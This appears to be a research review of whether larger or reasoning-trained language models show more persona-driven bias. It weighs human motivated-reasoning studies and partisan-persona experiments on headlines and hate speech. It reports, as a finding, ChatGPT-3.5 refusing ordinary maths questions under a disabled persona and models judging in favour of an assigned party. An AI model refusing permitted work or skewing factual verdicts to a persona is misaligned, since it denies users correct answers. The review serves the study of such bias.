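# Whether Larger Models and Reasoning Training Strengthen or Weaken Persona-Driven Bias

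## What persona-driven bias is and how capability could change it

Persona-driven bias is a change in a language model's judgment caused by an identity the prompt tells it to adopt, when that identity has no bearing on the correct answer. A developer or user assigns the identity with an instruction such as "you are a conservative voter". People write these instructions to build game characters, rehearse difficult conversations and simulate survey respondents. Models have grown larger, and developers now train many of them to reason at length before they answer. It is not yet known whether these two changes strengthen the bias, weaken it or leave it alone.

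Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, put the same mathematics question to ChatGPT-3.5 under two identities. The model solved it when told to be an able-bodied person, but when told to be a physically disabled person, it declined to answer and gave the disability as its reason. When the researchers asked it directly, without a persona, it answered that disability does not affect mathematical ability. Over 24 sets of questions, in subjects from physics to law, the disabled persona scored on average 33 per cent lower, in relative terms, than the able-bodied one. That figure comes from the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, so it is not an estimate for current models. Research in this field still uses the same basic set-up, in which one model answers the same item under two opposed identities.

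### Persona prompts

A persona instruction usually sits in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's messages and that governs the whole conversation. It can be as short as "You are" followed by a noun. Gupta and colleagues tested ten wordings by assigning the model a very detailed identity and then asking for its age, religion, hair colour and other details. They kept the three wordings under which the model made no mistakes. Results still varied considerably among those three. The average loss of accuracy for the disabled persona was 53 per cent under one of them, compared with 40 per cent across all three.

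Political personas range from a label to a short biography. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses two matched personas, each two sentences long. One is a progressive Democrat who believes in social justice and government programmes, and the other is a conservative Republican who believes in free markets and limited government. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) uses a longer persona, with statements about age, income, religion, home state, party, past votes and the public figures the persona hates, then removes three political layers one after another. The persona that remains still has an ideological label and opinions on issues such as health care. A long persona may therefore already contain the answer to the question that follows it. With only a label, the model must supply the opinions from what it learned in training, so a label is the cleaner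 test of the effect of identity alone.

Persona-driven bias also differs from obeying an order to argue for a position. In one condition, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) gives the model a political profile and a proposition but no stance, leaving the model to take whatever position follows from the profile. If the prompt had dictated the stance, the output would measure only obedience to that order, not the effect of the identity.

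### Whose identity it is

What an experiment measures depends on whether the prompt describes the model or the user. "You are a conservative" assigns an identity to the model, while "I am a conservative" describes the user. If the model leans conservative after the second prompt, it is showing sycophancy, the tendency to echo the views a user holds or seems to hold. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, tests both forms separately.

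Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the model's assigned persona and the user's identity in the same experiment. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas and varied whether the prompt disclosed the user's political identity and whether the user voiced an opinion. In five models, they also assigned the model a left, centrist or right persona. A panel of three language models scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The assigned persona shifted the starting point of the answers but had little effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then moved them. The two influences are therefore at least partly separate, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other. Results about user identity also depend on how it is signaled. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) signals it in six ways and gets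 different results from them.

The identity can also belong to a person the model is judging. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) asked models to predict drug side effects for patients with varied social backgrounds, and found that the models sometimes cited the background when they should have relied on clinical facts, for instance by generalising about Arabic-speaking patients and abdominal pain. This is bias in how a model treats other people, since the models were not told to play the patient. Model size or reasoning could affect it quite differently from bias in how a model plays a persona.

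### Judgments that an identity can favour

The mathematics question is a poor test of partisan bias because no answer to it suits disabled people better than another. ChatGPT-3.5 was reproducing a stereotype that disabled people have low competence. In an identity-consistent judgment task, such as judging a news headline that flatters one party, people with the assigned identity would be expected to prefer one verdict to the other. The preferred verdict is called identity-congruent.

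Many such tasks have no correct answer. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that partisan personas polarise which political messages a model endorses, and the dilemmas of Fu and colleagues are also open policy questions. Such a shift is hard to call an error, since a model that endorses a conservative message under a conservative persona has done what the prompt asked. Tasks with a known correct answer matter most because any shift the persona causes can be judged against that answer. A headline's truth, for example, does not depend on who reads it, so the persona can only move the model toward the truth or away from it. Some would still call a wrong answer in character good role-play, and that objection has force where the persona includes the false belief. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) reports a misinformation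 susceptibility of 96.3 per cent for a profile labelled conspiratorial and anti-climate, against 10.4 per cent for a pro-science one, which is close to what the labels already imply.

Questions with known answers don't always reveal persona-driven bias. *From Single to Societal* (2025) tested personas on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and found that accuracy hardly changed. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best and worst gender personas were 2.2 points apart in accuracy, while trustworthiness ratings differed by 10.8. Testing only neutral science questions would have missed most of the effect.

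An experiment on human trust provides the best template for a suitable task. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, collected 200 political headlines, half of them false, and had 356 people rate how good each would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. After discarding the neutral ones, they drew 33 true and 33 false headlines favouring each party. Two chatbots built on GPT 5.1, one configured to lean left and the other right, then judged whether each headline was true. The left-leaning one labelled 88 to 91 per cent of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 per cent. However, the researchers also restricted each chatbot to news outlets of its own side, so the effects of persona and sources can't be separated. They also report accuracy by whether a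 headline was true and not by which party it favours, the breakdown that would show a bias toward the persona.

### The congruence gap

The measure that such a breakdown would give is the congruence gap, G:

G = accuracy(congruent) − accuracy(incongruent)

An item counts as congruent when its correct verdict suits the persona. Research on people usually defines congruence slightly differently. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), for example, calls a headline congruent when it favours the participant's party, whether it is true or false. For G, a false headline that favours the persona's party is incongruent, because the correct verdict ("false") does not suit the persona.

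The table works through an example for a conservative persona, with 100 headlines in each group. All its numbers are invented.

| Headline | Correct verdict suits the persona | Smaller model, correct | Larger model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, favours Republicans | yes | 82 | 95 |
| False, favours Democrats | yes | 78 | 93 |
| True, favours Democrats | no | 72 | 80 |
| False, favours Republicans | no | 68 | 76 |

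The smaller model gets 80 per cent of congruent items right and 70 per cent of incongruent ones, so G is 10 points. For the larger model the figures are 94 and 78, and G is 16. Amplification is the difference between the two gaps:

A = G(more capable) − G(less capable)

Here A is 16 − 10 = +6 points, and any value above zero means that the bias has grown. The larger model is also more accurate in every row of the table, and overall accuracy rises from 75 to 86 per cent. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show the increase in bias. Grouping the rows by favoured party doesn't reveal the bias either. The smaller model scores 75 per cent on both Republican-friendly and Democrat-friendly headlines, because the persona's tendency to answer "true" raises accuracy on one row and lowers it on another, and the two effects cancel.

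G can mislead in several ways. The congruent headlines might simply be easier. Running the opposite persona on the same items and averaging the two gaps corrects for this, because each headline then counts once as congruent and once as incongruent, so its difficulty cancels out. A persona may also shift a model's general readiness to give one verdict. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), left and right personas judged hateful political posts. In the smallest text model, Llama-3.1-8B, left personas flagged 66 per cent of posts against liberals and 56 per cent of posts against conservatives, while right personas flagged 48 and 42 per cent. The difference mostly reflects a lower threshold for flagging rather than a defence of one's own side. Since every post in this test was hateful, a persona that flagged any criticism of its side, fair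 or unfair, would also have looked accurate. Mixing true and false items on each side, as the headline design does, guards against both problems. It does not guard against ceiling effects, where a model scores so close to 100 per cent that no gap has room to appear.

A related measure, persona robustness, covers only how much accuracy a model loses when given an irrelevant persona. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the worst score under any irrelevant persona minus the score with no persona. Some models lost almost 30 percentage points on some tasks when given just a name or a favourite colour. Such a loss has no political direction, so a model could have poor robustness and a congruence gap of zero.

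### What "more capable" can mean

In the simplest sense, a more capable model is a larger one, with more parameters (the numbers that training sets). A fair comparison uses models from one family, so that training data and methods differ as little as possible. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compare three sizes in each of three families; their Qwen2.5 models have 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Models in a family can still differ in more than size, since the smallest Llama model in the study comes from release 3.2 and the other two from 3.1.

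A model can also become more capable through reasoning training, without getting larger. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, lets it write long attempts, and adjusts its parameters so that attempts ending in a right answer become more likely. This form of reinforcement learning produces a model that writes a long reasoning trace before its final answer without being asked to. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) pair a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one in each of five families, such as o3-mini with GPT-4o mini. However, their main test assigns no persona. The paired models also differ in more than reasoning training. The Claude pair, for example, is Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which are generations apart.

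Chain-of-thought prompting is older than reasoning training and takes much less compute. The user asks the model to work step by step, and the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect ends with the prompt. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) adds such an instruction to its personas and reports worse performance without it. But the instruction does not eliminate persona-driven bias, at least in older models. When Gupta and colleagues told ChatGPT-3.5 to show its work on their multiple-choice questions, the disabled persona still declined many of them. Reasoning training might have a different effect, because it rewards steps that end in correct answers, while a prompt only requests steps. But a reward for solving mathematics problems does not determine how the model will use a longer trace when given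 a persona. It could use the extra steps to check the evidence or to build a better case for the verdict the persona prefers.

The cleanest comparison uses the thinking switch, a setting on some reasoning-trained models that turns the trace on or off when the model is used. The parameters are identical in both conditions, so any change in G comes from the reasoning and not from other differences in training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests five models this way, although the identities in its demographic test belong to people in the cases, not to the model. Many models offer several levels of reasoning effort instead of a simple on/off setting. Fu and colleagues chose the lowest effort that each model allowed, and He and colleagues ran GPT 5.1 at medium effort, so we can learn little from their results about how a long trace affects a persona.

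These senses of capability can come apart, and A could be positive for size and negative for the thinking switch. For each of them the competing views make different predictions:

- If capable models defend an assigned identity better, as one hypothesis about people holds that sophisticated reasoners do for their own, G rises with capability and A is positive.
- If capable models correct toward the evidence, G shrinks toward zero and A is negative wherever the weaker model had a positive gap.
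- If neither size nor reasoning has a general effect, A has no consistent sign, and its value depends on the model family, the persona and the task.

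## The human hypothesis that sophisticated reasoners are more biased

In the United States, the most cognitively sophisticated partisans often disagree most with their opponents about policy-relevant facts. The hypothesis that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their group identity began as an explanation of this pattern. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, accept the pattern but question this explanation.

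### Wanted conclusions need a justification

Psychologists call reasoning motivated when a wish about its outcome influences it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, separates the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People who want a particular conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and accept it only if they can build a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer. People who want to believe that they will do well academically, for example, may recall more of their past successes than their failures. People don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. When the opposing arguments are strong, they often have to give up the conclusion they wanted.

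It is easy to infer from Kunda's account that better reasoners are more biased, though she does not claim this herself. If people can believe what they want only when they can justify it, those who are better at building justifications should be able to believe more of what they want. But the inference may not hold, because they should also be better at spotting flaws in a weak case. Nor does extra thought always help people who only want to be accurate. In one experiment Kunda describes, people who expected to defend their predictions about someone reasoned in more complex ways, but uninformative details about that person swayed them more.

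### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, use the term identity-protective cognition for people's tendency to fit evidence to the position that prevails in their own group, because they could lose the group's support by dissenting. One voter's belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a voter who disagrees with their group about it can lose the trust of friends and even opportunities for work. It may therefore be sensible for each person to believe what the group believes, although a society in which everyone does this will struggle to agree on the facts. Kahan and colleagues expect the tendency to appear only where the answer to a factual question has become a sign of group membership. Whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, for example, is not such a question,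 and Americans are not polarised over it.

The rival explanation, the science comprehension thesis, is that people disagree because they have a weak grasp of evidence and rely on quick intuition. If that is right, partisans who are better with numbers should disagree less about what a set of numbers means. Under the identity-protective account, they should disagree more, because they have the same motive as other partisans to defend their side and more skill to do it with.

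### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

To test the two predictions, the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a problem with a table of results from a made-up study. They had also used word problems to measure each person's numeracy, which means both skill with numbers and the habit of using it carefully. On average, people got 3.7 of the word problems right.

In one version of the problem, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) gives the counts below for the task, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

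| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 / 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 / 128 = 83.6% |

About 75 per cent of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not, so users were more likely to get worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would make the cream look effective. One is to compare the 223 users who improved with the 75 who got worse, which ignores the people who went without the cream, most of whom also improved. The other is to compare the 223 users who improved with the 107 non-users who improved, which ignores the difference in group size, since 298 people used the cream and only 128 did not.

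Another version kept the numbers but swapped the column headings, so that the cream now helped. The other two versions replaced patients with cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns, and replaced rashes with crime. The ban was associated with falling crime in one version, the answer liberal Democrats would be expected to prefer, and with rising crime in the other, the answer expected to suit conservative Republicans. Each person saw only one version.

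Fifty-nine per cent of people got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better, as expected. In the top half for numeracy, 48 per cent were right, and in about the top tenth, 75 per cent were. Partisans on the two sides did equally well. In the gun ban version, only 57 per cent of that top tenth were right, and whether they were right depended on their politics.

Kahan and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a regression that compared partisans who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with partisans who answered three correctly. At high numeracy, partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their side than if it hurt their side. At low numeracy, they were 25 points more likely. The difference between these congruence gaps, which is the human version of amplification, is +20 points, with a margin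 of error of ±16 points.

Numeracy widened the gap because it reliably helped people only when the correct answer suited their politics. In that case, highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate ones by 21 points, and highly numerate liberals beat less numerate ones by 32. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantages were 3 and 11 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers explain this by selective effort. A quick look at the table suggests the wrong answer, and even highly numerate people stop there if they like it. If they don't, they keep working, compare the rates and find the correct answer, which suits their politics. Less numerate people may dislike the quick answer just as much but are less able to work out the correct one. The results also count against the idea that everyone simply picked their party's answer, because then less numerate partisans would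 have done as well as highly numerate ones whenever that answer was correct.

The result is less solid than its reputation. Seven correct answers put a person in roughly the top tenth of the sample, about 110 people, and only about half of them saw a gun-ban table. The 45-point figure therefore depends heavily on a curve fitted to the whole sample. The researchers also randomised which table people saw but could not randomise numeracy, and numerate people may differ from others in many ways, including how much they already know about politics.

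### The replication record

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, list ten earlier tests by other teams. One, in Australia, replicated the finding, six failed to, and three had mixed results. This count of papers can't give an average effect size, because the papers differ in topic, country and design, but it does show that the original result is hard to reproduce.

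Researchers disagree about how to classify some of the replications. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. They report that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no evidence of greater polarisation among highly numerate people. Stagnaro and colleagues count the later journal version as a failed replication. The lack of greater polarisation counts against the hypothesis that bias grows with ability. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues committed to a plan in advance, which guards against one common source of false findings. Stagnaro and colleagues class the result as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical paper, places it among the studies that did not find the effect.

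Kahan and his colleagues have disputed the failed replications. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported one in a study designed mainly to test a way of reducing bias. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether that study was a convincing replication. According to Stagnaro and colleagues, the original researchers also argued that the effect would appear only in a large sample representative of the US population, and that small convenience samples could miss it.

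Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to meet that objection. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits people by random selection from the national population, and one of the original researchers agreed that it was representative enough. In January 2022, 2,355 people each read about one of five policies: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. The tables used the same numbers as the original study. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, so identity did affect how they read the data. But numeracy helped almost equally with unwelcome and welcome answers, with regression coefficients of 0.110 and 0.111, so there was practically no amplification.

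On gun control alone, the estimate was the opposite of the original pattern, with a gap of about 19 points for people below the median in numeracy and 2 points for those above it, although chance could explain the difference. Only the taxation result leaned toward the original pattern, and chance could explain that too. Each topic had about 470 readers, fewer than the 550 or so who saw a gun-ban table in the original experiment, so the single-topic results are weak evidence. The combined result is the strongest evidence available on the question, and it goes against the hypothesis.

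Even the partisan gap can disappear when the topic changes. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), one of the six failures in the list, gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them. These subjects were divisive in American politics, so divisiveness alone is apparently not enough to produce the bias.

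### Prior beliefs without a motive

People who belong to different parties also hold different beliefs about the world. Kahan and colleagues could randomise the data in the table but not participants' existing beliefs about guns. Liberals may expect a gun ban to reduce crime because of what they have read and heard, rather than because they want to protect their standing. Tappin and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind often can't separate the effects of such beliefs from those of political identity. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s had already raised this objection to all the evidence then available for motivated reasoning.

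Prior beliefs could produce the whole pattern, including its growth with numeracy. Suppose that two people expect a ban to reduce crime and neither cares what their friends think. They glance at a table in which crime rose in 223 cities with the ban and fell in 75. The result surprises them, so they look for a mistake. The more numerate one works out the rates and finds that crime rose less often in cities with the ban than in cities without it. The other looks just as hard but finds nothing. If the headings were swapped, a glance would suggest that the ban worked. Neither person would be surprised, so neither would check, and both would be wrong. In this example, numeracy helps only when the correct answer matches the prior belief. Surprise prompts the checking that Kahan and colleagues attribute to threat, and most people would call it good practice to double-check a surprising result.

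Expectations may have affected people's answers in the original experiment. People of average politics and numeracy did 26 points better when the correct answer was that crime had risen. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides expected a gun ban to fail.

Yu and Opfer offer more direct evidence. They gave the task to 1,000 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid jobs, after asking what effect they expected a gun ban or a skin cream to have. The motivated numeracy effect appeared when the researchers grouped people by prior attitude, but not when they grouped them by political identity. This is what one would expect if beliefs matter more than political identity. The study is weaker than a fully preregistered one on a representative panel, because the researchers had already analysed data from 429 participants when they registered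 their plan, and 53 per cent of the sample were Democrats.

The same study suggests that much of the error in this task is unrelated to politics. When Yu and Opfer drew the data as two lines of equal length, shaded to show the proportion of each outcome, accuracy was 75 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with the table. The improvement was similar whether the data supported people's politics, contradicted them or had no bearing on them.

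Prior beliefs explain only part of the advantage for answers that suited a person's politics. When Stagnaro and colleagues included those beliefs in their analysis, the advantage fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Some of the remaining advantage could still reflect beliefs that the survey measured imperfectly. Even so, the best current interpretation is that political identity modestly biases how people interpret data, and that the size of this bias does not depend on their skill with numbers.

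### What carries over to a language model

A language model can take the same test under an assigned persona, and researchers such as Pate and colleagues have already run human motivated-reasoning studies on models. The experiment is in some ways easier to control with a model, because a researcher can vary its reasoning ability and assigned party, which isn't possible with a human participant. The researcher can also show it all four tables, but should first change the counts, because the originals have been in print for years and a model may have learned the answer in training.

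Prior beliefs remain a problem, because an instruction such as "you are a conservative voter" may change what a model treats as likely about guns as well as which side it takes. To separate the two, a researcher can write a prompt describing a conservative who thinks that gun bans reduce crime, which is hard to arrange with people, and check whether the model's reading of the table follows the party or the belief.

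Kahan and colleagues' explanation for the bias is harder to apply to models. People who break with their group can lose friends, standing and work. A model with an assigned persona has only an instruction, and it loses none of these by reading the table correctly. Post-training may have rewarded it for staying in character, but that reward would apply to any character, including one with no political loyalties.

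Selective effort may not transfer to models either. People stop early partly because careful thought is tiring, but a model trained to reason may compute both rates every time. Kunda's point about justification depends less on the source of the motive, so it could apply even to a reasoning trace that only the prompt had steered toward a verdict. A congruence gap that grew with capability would therefore match Kahan and colleagues' result without supporting their explanation, because a model could produce the same pattern by following the prompt or by drawing on beliefs it associates with the persona.

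## The view that more capable models defend an assigned identity better

Larger models should be better at defending an assigned identity because they tend to have more background knowledge, follow instructions more closely and write better arguments. Suppose a model is given the instruction "you are a conservative voter" and must judge a headline reporting that charter schools in one state overspent their budgets. The instruction doesn't mention schools, so to lean toward calling the headline false, the model has to draw on the fact that many American conservatives support charter schools and would find the headline unwelcome. It has to keep applying the persona to what looks like a plain question of fact. If the evidence for the headline is strong, it may also need a reason to reject it, such as a flaw in how the auditors counted spending.

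If this is right, a small model may look even-handed only because it can't identify whom a headline helps. A larger model in the same family would be able to, and would therefore show the bias.

Knowledge and obedience could strengthen persona-driven bias even in a model that answers with a single word, but skill in argument can do so only if the model reasons before it answers. A finding that larger models are more biased would therefore support part of the view without showing that reasoning training also increases bias.

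"Defend" is also a loose word when applied to a model. The claim is only that a more capable model's verdicts favor the persona's side more often. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* similarly treats its partisan personas as a controlled experimental condition, not as evidence that a model has stable political beliefs.

### How an identity could steer a chain of thought

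Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, describe a mechanism by which reasoning could make such a bias worse. Their theory is about people, but it treats the human mind as something like a language model. People act, on this account, by completing familiar patterns, as if asking what someone like them would normally do in their position. In symbols,

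a ∼ p(· | o, z)

where o is what the person observes, z is what they currently have in mind, p is the network of patterns they have learned, and a is the next thought or action, drawn from the possibilities that p makes likely. Each thought then becomes part of z and influences the next one. An identity that is present in z at the start can therefore affect every later step, both directly and through the earlier thoughts it has already shaped. A persona prompt puts an identity in the corresponding place in a language model, the text on which it conditions each new word.

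The researchers apply the theory to the gun-ban table from the motivated numeracy experiment. They write out the thoughts of an imagined participant who supports gun control and sees a table in which the ban did badly:

1. The participant notices that the question is about a gun ban, and that belief in gun control is part of their political identity.
2. A glance at the table shows that crime fell in more of the cities with a ban than it rose in. This fits the belief.
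3. To be sure, the participant compares the rates, and finds that crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a ban.
4. The result is surprising, so the participant suspects a mistake in the calculation or in their reading of the numbers.
5. The participant then finds a possible flaw. The cities without a ban were probably different to begin with, so a comparison of rates is not valid, and the number of cities that improved is a safer guide.
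6. The participant concludes that the ban reduced crime.

Ability matters most at the fifth step, because a more numerate person has more sophisticated ways to explain a result away. The objection raised there is reasonable, since cities that pass gun bans may well differ from cities that don't, and a weak reasoner might never think of it. But it applies equally to the raw number of improved cities, which the participant goes on to trust. A good enough reasoner might notice that too, though the trace is written on the assumption that this participant doesn't.

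Kahan and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, in which numerate people who like the quick answer stop at step 2 and never work out the rates. The imagined participant works out the rates and then dismisses them. A reasoning-trained model that always computes both rates could not be biased by stopping early, but it could still become biased if it dismissed a correct calculation.

The trace is an illustration, not the recorded reasoning of a participant or a model. Leibo and colleagues cite the motivated numeracy experiment to support the claim that numeracy makes this kind of rationalization easier, but that experiment recorded people's answers, not their reasoning. The large replication by Stagnaro and colleagues also found that the bias did not grow with numeracy.

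The theory predicts that reasoning becomes more biased with length only when something, such as an identity, steers it. Otherwise, longer reasoning can help, as in a well-known puzzle that the same paper discusses. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but a longer chain of reasoning sets up the two equations and reaches the right answer, 5 cents.

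The theory is also hard to apply to an assigned persona. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which a person can state and must keep in mind, from implicit norms, which repetition has built into the network. When the two conflict, they expect behaviour to follow the implicit norm, and they compare this to how changing a model's parameters alters its behaviour more reliably than a prompt does. In the gun-ban trace, the political identity is the implicit norm and "calculate the ratios" is the explicit one. For a reasoning-trained model with a persona prompt, the roles may be reversed, since the identity is a sentence in the prompt and the habit of calculating comes from training. The theory could then predict that the model will calculate the ratios despite its persona. This is uncertain because the model's associations with "conservative" are also in its parameters.

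### Larger models express a wider range of politics

There is better evidence that larger models know more about what an identity implies and act on it more fully. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, 200,000 short character descriptions from a synthetic collection called PersonaHub. The characters include a retired Olympic athlete and a parent who works in computational linguistics. Answering as each character, the models responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each axis runs from −10 to +10. The study included two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion), which allows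 a comparison by size.

The researchers divided the compass into a grid and counted the squares in which at least one character landed. From the smaller to the larger model, this coverage rose from 35 to 49 per cent in the Llama pair and from 14 to 37 per cent in the Qwen pair. Coverage is a generous measure, because one character in 200,000 is enough to count a square as covered. The characters' average distance from their common centre rose from 0.76 to 1.28 in the Qwen pair but fell slightly in the Llama pair, from 1.52 to 1.45, so the larger Llama's extra range came from a minority of characters far from the centre.

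In a second experiment, the team added the words "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" to every description. On average, the right-authoritarian label moved the smaller Qwen model 1.6 points to the right on the economic scale and 1.4 points toward the authoritarian end of the social scale, compared with 5.6 and 6.9 points for the larger one. In the Llama pair, the economic shift was almost the same at both sizes (4.5 and 4.7 points), but the social shift nearly doubled, from 3.7 points in the smaller model to 7.2 in the larger one.

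The left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on economic questions, the smaller Qwen by as much as 2.8 points. All three large models moved left as instructed. A small model that moves right when it plays a left-wing character would show little ordinary partisan bias on an economic question, so this result fits the idea that small models sometimes look unbiased only because they play the part badly.

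Model size also seems to affect the politics a model infers for a character without an added political label. Characters connected with history tended to answer to the left of the model's average, and characters connected with business answered to the right of it, especially on economic questions. These differences were larger in the bigger Llama and Qwen models. Some of the original descriptions mention politics, such as one of a socialist historian, so the models weren't always inferring it from a job or hobby.

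Bernardelle and colleagues warn against inferring a general scaling law from these results. Not every measure rises with size; for example, the standardised effect of the right-authoritarian label on economic answers was slightly smaller in the larger Llama 3.1 than in the smaller one. Developers may also have given the large and small models different post-training. The larger models were mostly more stable when the researchers reordered the answer options, but not when they reworded the instructions. The differences in coverage largely persisted after the rewording and appeared again with 20,000 personas from a different synthetic collection.

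Even if size has this effect, the test consists of opinion questions, so the study measures persona fidelity (how closely answers match those expected of the character) and not persona-driven bias. The software also limited each model's output to one of the four answer options, so no model could write out an argument before answering.

### Hate-speech judgments under left and right personas

Civelli and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Bernardelle's, used similar personas on a task with labelled answers. Their work links model size more directly to partisan judgment. Of the six open models they tested, three took only text (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B) and three also took images (Idefics3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B).

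Each model first took the Political Compass Test as every PersonaHub character. For each model, the researchers then chose 400 characters with politically extreme answers, 100 from each corner of the compass. These characters judged whether items were hateful in one dataset of 10,000 texts, some of which attacked groups such as women, Muslims or Black people, and another of 458 memes. For a third dataset of 688 Reddit posts abusing political groups, the researchers separately chose 200 characters from the far economic left and 200 from the far right.

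To see whether characters with similar politics judged alike, the team compared every pair of characters using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two characters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The last column of the table gives the effect size as Cohen's d. This is the difference in average kappa between pairs with the same politics and pairs with different politics, divided by the typical spread of kappa among pairs. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

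| Task | Model | Kappa, same politics | Kappa, different politics | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hate speech | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.158 |
| General hate speech | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.633 |
| Political abuse | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 0.562 | 0.560 |
| Political abuse | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.583 | 0.414 | 0.900 |
| Hateful memes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.065 |
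| Hateful memes | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.859 | 0.832 | 0.373 |

The effect size is larger for the bigger model in all three comparisons. On general hate speech it quadruples, but the gap in kappa is still only about 0.04. The change on political abuse matters more, because the gap in kappa grows from 0.09 to 0.17 and the share of posts on which at least one character disagrees with the others rises from 84 to 96 per cent.

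The meme comparison is the weakest of the three. When assigned a persona, Qwen2.5-VL-7B labelled only 3 to 6 per cent of the memes as hateful, whatever the persona's politics. Such low rates leave little room for political differences between personas, so the low effect size may reflect the model's failure at the task.

#### From a general threshold to taking sides

Agreement scores show that characters with the same politics judge alike, but not whom they protect. For that, the team compared how often left and right characters flagged abuse of each political group, using an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. In the 70B model, left characters flagged 63.1 per cent of posts abusing right-wingers, and right characters flagged 75.9 per cent:

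odds for left characters = 0.631 / 0.369 = 1.71

odds for right characters = 0.759 / 0.241 = 3.15

odds ratio = 1.71 / 3.15 = 0.543

A ratio below 1 means that right characters are more likely to flag the post, and a ratio above 1 means that left characters are. For the same posts abusing right-wingers, the 8B model has a ratio of 1.761, so its left characters flagged more of them than its right characters did. This was true for all seven groups in the data, from communists to conservatives, so the left characters were more likely to call a post hateful, whichever group it targeted. In the 70B model, the ratio is above 1 for the four groups on the left and below 1 for the three on the right, so each set of characters flagged more abuse of its own side than the opposing set did.

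These detection rates give a rough congruence gap. Every post in the set is hateful, so the correct verdict suits a character whenever the post attacks that character's own side. In the 70B model, left characters caught 69.6 per cent of abuse of liberals and 53.9 per cent of abuse of conservatives, a gap of 15.7 points. Right characters caught 61.6 per cent of abuse of conservatives and 51.0 per cent of abuse of liberals, a gap of 10.6 points. The average is 13 points. If one set of characters is quicker to flag everything, that raises one gap and lowers the other, so averaging removes most of the effect. The table gives the same calculation for three pairs of targets.

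| Targets compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 2 points | 12 points | 13 points |
| Democrats and Republicans | 1 point | 6 points | 14 points |
| Left-wingers and right-wingers | 2 points | 10 points | 16 points |

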